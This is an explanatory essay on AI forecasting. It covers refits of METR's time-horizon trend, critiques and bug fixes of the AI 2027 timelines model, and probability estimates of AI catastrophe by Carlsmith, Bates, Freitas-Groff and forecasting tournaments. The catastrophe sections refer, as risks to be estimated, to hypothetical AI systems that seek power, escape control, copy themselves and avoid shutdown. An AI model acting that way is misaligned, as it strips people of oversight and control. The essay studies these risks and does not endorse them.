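METR's straight line assumes a constant doubling time. In 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested that assumption by refitting the data with a Bayesian version of the model used to score school exams. The model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each task, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability could follow one of four paths over time: linear, which is METR's exponential growth in horizons; quadratic, which accelerates; power-law, which can speed up or slow down; or saturating, which levels off.

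The usual score for comparing such fits measures how well each curve predicts results left out of the fitting. The four scores were within about 6 points of each other. The points are natural logarithms, so a gap of 6 would favour one curve by a factor of about 400 if the scores were exact. But the scores are estimates and have errors, and the post treats the curves as tied. The curves' forecasts differ much more. In this table, the model completes half the tasks of the stated length, and the 95% intervals are in brackets.

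| Path of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

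Someone who published only the linear forecast would give a 95% interval that starts in June 2031, after the central dates from both the power law and the quadratic.

The refit also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. Fitting this curve to METR's data barely changed the probabilities for that date, so its forecast came almost entirely from the prior. The post's formal priors came from AI coding tools, and its author thought they looked reasonable but did not test how much they affected the results. With this much data, the priors may matter little for the other curves.

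A METR researcher objected in the comments that the refit had left out the oldest models, and that data back to 2019 would probably favour the line or a power law that accelerates only slightly. When the refit's author added the older models, the gap between the scores shrank to about 3 points, but the longer record had a visible kink that no single smooth curve matched well. Korenblit later fitted a line with one bend, in early 2024. Ability rose more than seven times as fast after the bend, and the bent line received 64% of the weight when he compared it with the other curves. This supports a sudden change of pace over a steady acceleration, but it does not show how likely another bend is or in which direction it would go.

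The list of candidate curves is also a judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared seven shapes on several measures of capability, including METR's. The settings for four of them allow progress to speed up but not to slow down, which amounts to giving a slowdown zero prior probability. That restriction is sensible for testing whether progress has accelerated, but a forecaster who borrowed those four curves would rule out a slowdown without deciding to. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted METR's data with an S-curve, which assumes an eventual slowdown, and disputed that growth is exponential.

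Disagreements about the level of the horizon affect the forecast less than disagreements about its path. The refit's 80% horizons were about a tenth as long as METR's. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version, whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, and he suspected that the refit had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The two versions differ by a factor of about 20. But the refit's own strict and lenient definitions of an 80% horizon differ by a factor of about ten, and switching between them moves the 125-year date by only one or two years.

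### Doublings that keep getting shorter

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on an accelerating curve. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built its timelines model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They gave 45% weight to the case in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

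Doublings that shrink at a constant rate add up to a finite time. If the first takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, infinitely many of them take

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, that is ten times the first doubling. The table assumes a first doubling of 4 months.

| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
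| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 8% less time | 28 months | 41 months | 50 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 80 months | Never |
| 5% more time | 50 months | 132 months | Never |

In the top row, the second ten doublings take only nine months. This hides disagreements about the target. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed an 80% horizon of about a month and a half, and Lifland thought ten years. The longer horizon is about 80 times the shorter, but with their starting values of 15 minutes and 4.5 months, the shrinking doublings reach the two targets less than eight months apart. With constant doublings the gap would be 28 months. (Both figures leave out any speed-up from AI helping with research, which their model added separately.)

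In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model after reading its code. He objected most to this curve. With those starting values it becomes infinite after 45 months, at the start of 2029, however short today's horizon is and however long the target. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The 10% was also fixed, with no range around it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. To show how little the data constrained it, titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three adjustable numbers each. Both matched METR's points closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

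The AI Futures Project replied in detail later that year. On the nanosecond test, it argued that the difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI can already do rather than on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. This is a fair answer, but it means that the 4.5 months and the 10% make sense only with a starting horizon of about 15 minutes, which a reader could not tell from the numbers. The group agreed that many curves fit the data. It still defended the accelerating curve and said it should have given that curve more than 45%, relying on conceptual arguments because the data could not decide between the curves.

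It did concede several errors. The most consequential was in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up AI research. The model set the current speedup at a factor of 1.1 and the speedup from a superhuman coder at 8.5. The code interpolated between them geometrically, so the halfway value was the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 plus the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or about 1.9. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down, while Jurkovic's own estimate was a speedup of 3% to 30%.

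Fixing that line alone moved the median nine months later. In the version that extends METR's trend, all the corrections together, including some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. None of these changes came from news about AI. Titotal and Johnson could find the errors because the code was public, and the group paid them $500 each.

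The group also conceded that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend was drawn separately as a rough illustration, not generated by the model. A bug had also given the graph a different shape from the one its caption described. People had been comparing new AI models against it to see whether the forecast was on track.

### The difficulty of the next doubling

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, which readers can run on a website. The milestone is now the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The old 10% is now an adjustable input called the doubling difficulty growth factor. It plays the role of r in the formula above but applies to the growth in effective computation that each doubling requires rather than the months it takes. A value of 1 gives exponential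 growth, and lower values give acceleration. Lifland's median is 0.92.

The group gives two reasons for a value below 1. The first is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would give it an infinite time horizon, because the horizon depends on how long tasks take people. To reach infinity with a finite amount of computation, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which AI has to pick up field by field, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and catching one's own mistakes, skills that carry over from one project to another.

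In its write-up for *AI 2027*, the group itself had doubted the argument from infinity, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats people. If even a superhuman system fails more often on longer tasks, its success rate may drop below 80% at some very long but finite length. titotal quoted that passage and added that an infinite horizon, read literally, means completing a task that would take a person infinite time, which he did not think it reasonable to expect. The AI Futures Project still accepts that the horizon may stay finite but now thinks it less likely. A bigger weakness is that the argument concerns only where the curve ends up. The group admits that growth could conceivably stay exponential until AI is almost superhuman and then rise much faster. To get a number, Lifland had to estimate from his own programming experience how much harder each doubling is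 than the next. He expected the acceleration to become substantial somewhere between tasks of a few weeks and tasks of several months, and his estimates suggested that the model's curve bends too early. He kept it because he found no equally simple curve that did better. He set the value at 0.92 partly because something like 0.7 would match past data badly.

One of the main researchers behind METR's original paper wrote in early 2026 that this input alone can move the forecast date for the automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. METR finds the argument for eventual acceleration good but has little data on its strength. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, reported a smaller effect. With his other inputs unchanged, switching to exponential growth delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling seen since 2024, the date was 2030.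 The two reports need not conflict, because the size of the effect depends on the other inputs. In the table of doublings, the same change in r delays the date by 14 months if the target is ten doublings away and by 45 months if it is twenty.

Kokotajlo leaned against treating the acceleration in METR's data since 2024 as settling the question in favour of a value below 1. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including ones he did not expect to accelerate. Companies had also just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and they could not keep increasing that spending at the same pace.

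In February 2026 METR published a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, with eight inputs, which forecast that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the growth factor and preferred to work from how much AI speeds up research. One of the AI Futures modellers doubted that anyone could measure the speed-up well enough to narrow the range. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of near-complete automation before 2040. Kwa answered that he was less certain than his model's results implied.

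### Changing the answer by hand

Forecasters often adjust a model's output to reach their all-things-considered forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both kinds of date, so readers can see the size of the adjustment. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, about a year and a half later than his model's median of late 2030. He allowed for unknown mistakes and gaps in the model, and for a shortage of training data, which the model did not represent.

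For AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Lifland adjusted in the other direction, to a median of January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model's later stages were too slow because they left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Together, the two adjustments cut the gap between the median dates for the two milestones from nearly six years to two and a half. Readers who want to know how much warning the world would get between the milestones should therefore examine his adjustments at least as closely as his model.

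Lifland had made a similar adjustment in April 2025. With his inputs, the two versions of the *AI 2027* model gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030. He later said he was glad he had allowed for unknown errors. The corrected model's date of November 2029 supports his adjustment, because the errors had made the dates too early, as he expected, but it does not show that 2030 was right. Kokotajlo made a simpler change to the new model's output, adding a year to each date and widening the range on both sides.

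Even without adjustments, one model can produce several headline dates. *AI 2027* took its title from the single most likely year. The median was later because the forecast has a long tail of later dates. Running the model once with every input set to its median gives a third date. Several newspapers compared dates of different kinds and reported the difference as if the forecasters had changed their minds.

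### What moved the forecasts in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group had added newly tested AI models and switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks. Both men had also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. METR's new trend was one reason, but it gives a doubling time of about 3, 4 or 6.5 months depending on which of three start years is used, so the forecasters still had to decide how much of the past to count. In the simple formula, the wait is proportional to the doubling time, so going from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait by 27%.

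In August the AI Futures Project changed how it reached its dates, though the dates moved only slightly. It had relied on the time horizon alone, but nobody could say which horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagreed too much about the growth factor. It therefore added two methods, which extend trends in AI companies' revenue and in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods and gave uplift the most weight.

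A simplified version of the uplift method needs only the current uplift, the uplift that would correspond to an automated coder, and the doubling time of the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated these at 2, about 20 and five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This method is easier to follow than the horizon model, and its target is easier to understand, but today's uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study, while an Anthropic staff survey from April averaged 4. If the true figure were 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study, the same calculation would give 33 months. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of only two months. An adjustment for an unusually strong new model raised that to three and a half, and Kokotajlo settled on five partly because colleagues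 he respects thought progress was slower.

All three methods gave him nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he supplied the uncertain inputs for every method and already had a date in mind. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views. It had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simplified model's output before he set his uplift numbers. Brendan Halstead, who was forecasting with the group's model for the first time, thought his output was too confident and cut the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

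The August update also changed the question, because the forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Earlier write-ups had implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had been assuming no delays. The difference between an August date and an earlier one therefore reflects a change in a forecaster's view only if that forecaster was already leaving slowdowns out.

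## Priors in estimates of AI catastrophe

To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, a forecaster has to judge when advanced AI will arrive, whether it would pursue goals that nobody intended, whether companies would deploy it anyway, and whether people could stop it once things went wrong. METR has no trend line for the last three. Some forecasters break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Others start from how often comparable disasters have happened and adjust that rate.

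### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities he gave to six premises. His argument is about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could do with power over people. He worried that such a system would have a reason to seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with most goals.

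Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
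| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach, so people could survive one. He briefly explained each number. For example, he gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control.

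The first number is a capability forecast. Carlsmith based it on his own view of AI progress, Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion, and he encouraged readers to substitute their own forecasts. A reader who is now certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 can divide his answer by 0.65, which gives 7.9%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. A change to the first premise cannot explain the whole increase, so he must have become more worried about a later premise or about routes to catastrophe that the argument leaves out. Readers cannot tell which, because his note gives no new probabilities for the premises.

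When an estimate multiplies six probabilities, small differences in each one change the result a lot. Six premises at 60% each give about 5%, and six at 90% give about 53%. Putting every premise at 54% when it should be 60% makes the result 47% too low. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

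Carlsmith called none of his six numbers a prior, but he mentioned two general doubts that work like one. He had a sense that visions of the future "of this type" usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. He tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into his probabilities. The 5% therefore already includes a discount, of unknown size, for being a speculative story. A sceptical reader who cuts the 5% again for the same reason is counting that doubt twice.

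### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

An argument can make a scenario look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this common mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discussed two ways it can happen.

When people estimate the chance of a later step towards catastrophe, they may fail to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of two bad steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so a forecaster who treats them as independent would put the chance of both at 25%. But if the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the chance of the second to 82% and makes the correct chance of both 41%.

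People may also dislike giving very high probabilities. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 90%, and multiplies the steps' probabilities together, will give at most 35% to a story with ten practically certain steps and at most 12% to one with twenty.

Carlsmith replied that using few premises can mislead in the other direction. Someone who judges "AI disempowers humanity" in one step may forget how many separate things have to happen first, and some events really do require many. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is weak support because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, and he said he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

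He did accept a related point, that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product of his premise probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and he said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

Bates's survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a rough check on the size of the bias. It asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on a modified version of Carlsmith's steps, which assumed that AGI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and covered only AI that escapes control. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The same people gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the overall probability. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the two figures were 29.6%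 and 39.1%.

The direct answers were about a quarter to a third higher, as the objection predicts. That gap is modest next to Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40%. The comparison is also inexact, because multiplying the average answers is different from multiplying each person's answers and then averaging.

Whoever sets up the argument also chooses which outcome to split into steps before assigning any probability, and that outcome becomes less likely with every added step. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps to disaster. In a later study of worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried ones split survival instead, summing up their position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival needs six things and each has a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

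### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund's central estimate of the probability of catastrophe, given AGI, was 15%. Bates had searched two forums for estimates built from explicit steps and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it in which the reviewers had put in their own numbers. He thought all of them had neglected the effect of uncertainty about each step.

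Bates borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to study why humanity sees no alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a program picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers together. It does this 5,000 times, and Bates treated each result as a world we might be living in.

In an invented survey that illustrates the method, one respondent answers 90% to all six questions and the other answers 30%. The average answer to each question is 60%, so multiplying the averages gives 4.7%. Picking one respondent's answer to each question at random gives 64 equally likely combinations. The product is 53% for one combination and 2% or less for 42 of them. The mean of all 64 products is still 4.7%, but the median is 2%. One low answer can make a product very small, and high answers to the other questions cannot offset it because no probability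 exceeds 100%.

Bates's real survey showed the same pattern. Slightly more than half of his simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and gave 1.6% as his headline estimate.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of his results, not their mean or median. It is calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. In the discussion of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but not on the contest, argued that this was the wrong average for a probability that someone intends to act on. Suppose a bet is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and it pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The ordinary mean is 25%, at which the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds is about 9%, at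 which the bet seems to lose $11 on average. Anyone who could take many such bets would make money by using the ordinary mean.

Other commenters thought the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable default for combining several forecasters' opinions, and the commenter from the foundation agreed. But once a person has combined those opinions into their own uncertainty, they should act on the ordinary mean. Bates said he had only a weak preference for his average and would rather the fund stopped relying on single numbers. He thought a funder should prepare one plan for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world, and spend more on finding out which world it is in.

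The choice of average changed the headline estimate substantially. The commenter put the ordinary mean of the simulations at 9.65%, and Bates's essay puts it at perhaps around 15%. If the program draws the six answers independently, the mean should be close to 18.7%, the product of the average answers, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. These three figures differ, but each is at least six times the headline estimate.

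Even the claim that most worlds are low-risk depends on how someone divides them. The same commenter imagined a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. The same 10% total could come from a 50% chance of a 19% risk and a 50% chance of a 1% risk, or from a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. A division is useful if it follows a fact people could discover, such as whether AI is hard to control. Bates instead divided his worlds by which respondent's opinion the program happened to pick.

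Combining different people's answers across steps causes a further problem when those answers are correlated. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" to such correlation. In the invented survey, the first respondent's estimate is 53% and the second's is 0.07%, for an average of 27%. But 62 of the 64 combinations mix the two respondents' answers into a view that neither holds, and the low values of these combinations pull the mean down to 4.7%. Real respondents are less extreme, but people who expect AI to be hard to align may well also expect it to be hard to contain. If so, the low-risk majority comes partly from the mixing.

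### Which disasters are comparable

Starting from a base rate avoids the long chain but requires a set of past cases. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers several reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. The table shows three of them, with the estimates in each averaged in two ways.

| Reference class | Ordinary weighted mean | Geometric weighted mean |
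|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

In the column of ordinary means, the figure for the first class is over a thousand times the figure for the last. Within the first class, the choice of average changes the figure by a factor of about 13, so the dispute over Bates's headline applies here too.

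The middle row also needs its own prior, because no invention has driven humanity extinct and the record alone would give a probability of zero. Freitas-Groff added half an extinction and half a survival to the record, where Laplace's rule would add a whole one of each. After a hypothetical 80 threatening inventions and no extinctions, his version gives 0.6% and Laplace's gives 1.2%. We cannot tell from the record which is better. He warned that these estimates depend heavily on the prior.

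Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can always answer with another class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his results, the case for serious worry depends mostly on what people have done to other animals. He offered the figures as starting points and encouraged readers to adjust them for other arguments.

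### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the estimates of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast better.

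The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. The experts' median odds were about eight times as high. Either different priors or different readings of the evidence could produce that gap alone, and the medians are not enough to tell which did.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that superforecasters and domain experts did not materially change each other's views during a four-month tournament, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The superforecasters had earned that title by accurately forecasting questions that resolve within a few years, so their records, like the tournament's own short-range scores, are only indirect evidence about who is right on extinction.

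### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, who concentrated on the risk from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their medians are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

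At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason they had changed their estimates. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

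The institute considered several explanations. Lack of effort was unlikely, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Misunderstanding was also unlikely, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, though one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the claim that survival needs many things to go right.

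Participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them, while years of progress without those capabilities appearing would reassure the concerned group. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

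The 5% is for one question, so it does not show that differing priors explain the other 95%. Several questions together might explain more, although the institute did not know how far their answers would overlap. It also gave no figure for the share of disagreement that comes from starting assumptions. It did find that the groups expected different things in the long run. They agreed that AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median date at which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

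Over a thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) opened with this result. The thousand-year question also counted large falls in population and very low human well-being, and this broader range of outcomes may partly explain why the groups agreed more.

The starting assumptions resemble Freitas-Groff's reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, and also put more trust in arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why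 it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against it.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If people partly follow those around them, ten similar estimates from one community provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

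### Catastrophes that people survive

In 2026, a much larger panel gave estimates that seem far more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT's FutureTech group and their colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds so that researchers can see where they agree. The experts judged that if companies and governments carry on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Five stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures.

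This estimate differs greatly from the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, but the two groups were estimating different events. The researchers' summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains the last as civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

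The panel's financial threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that a cyberattack as costly as Hurricane Katrina would meet it, even if nobody died. Carlsmith's report cites a cost of about $160 billion for Katrina and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. A superforecaster could agree with the panel about all 18 risks and keep an estimate of 0.38% for extinction without contradicting themselves.

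Carlsmith's table shows how much the threshold for catastrophe matters, even for a single forecaster. Multiplying the probabilities of his first four premises gives a 14% chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI causes over a trillion dollars of damage, which is ten times the panel's financial threshold. Including the next two premises gives a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone could report either figure as "Carlsmith's probability of AI catastrophe".

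Combining the panel's 18 risks into an overall probability also requires another judgement, about how the risks are related. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if all 18 described the same event. Several categories do overlap. For example, a cyberattack might use dangerous capabilities that a company developed under competitive pressure.

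Loose vocabulary makes such mix-ups easy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that a well-known article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and proposes that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of extinction. This definition would help, but it would exclude much of what Carlsmith was estimating. The paper says his report is about disempowerment that ends in extinction, although his definition of an existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive without any control over what happens to them.

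## How forecasters justify a prior

Davidson and Carlsmith both gave reasons for their numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such reasons could ever persuade a sceptic. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026, argues that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can point to similar past cases, deduce the number from a theory they both trust, or ask the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

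Narayanan and Kapoor derive their standard from the principle that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts what people do because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain the probability to the public, and it can get that explanation only from the forecaster. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody a reason, because people can ignore the odds. The duty to explain is strongest when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall more on some people than others. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would burden everyone who now benefits from open models, in order to protect against a speculative future risk.

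They also think errors in small probabilities matter. Risks of 1% and 0.01% may both sound low, but with billions of lives at stake, 1% is enough to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They think governments should reject restrictions on AI development, because they expect restrictions to increase the risk, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

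One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk and leave out why they might underestimate it, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Someone who thinks inaction also needs justifying will disagree, and evidence about forecasting can't settle that dispute.

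The argument covers only existential risk. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay, they added that forecasters do not intend to mislead and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI forecasters, which he considers extremely valuable. In the original essay, he and Kapoor had already accepted forecasts of AI milestones, since people can build a track record on them, but they criticized how forecasters define them. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, over 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams, which they thought meant little for policy.

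### Choosing the past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that switching to another sensible class might change the estimate by 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, Tetlock noted that forecasters could compare its exit with failed negotiations, with countries that left international agreements or with forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human extinction from AI differs from such events only in degree, but they think the difference is extreme. In their view, the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

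Even thousands of closely related cases may not be enough to justify a prior. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. On logarithmic scales, the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls along a nearly straight line. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more. The exponent that sets the line's slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period.

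A forecaster could defend using either the years with the shallow slope or the years with the steep one. If the two lines agree on how often an attack kills at least 1,000 people, they differ by a factor of about 30,000 (1,000 to the power of 1.5) on how often one kills at least a million. Both classes contain only real terrorist attacks, so they match their target much better than extinct mammals match humans facing AI. The large differences between the answers from Freitas-Groff's reference classes are therefore not surprising.

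Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the essay soon after it appeared. She argued that many of the most serious risks lack a clear reference class, but that people have to reason about them anyway. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still need to judge whether a new conflict might. She thought much of the value comes from asking how particular events would change an estimate.

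In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 before the attack, ten times the stated figure. This supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had called the risk negligible. But consistency is a weak test, because people can hold almost any prior consistently.

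### Deducing a probability

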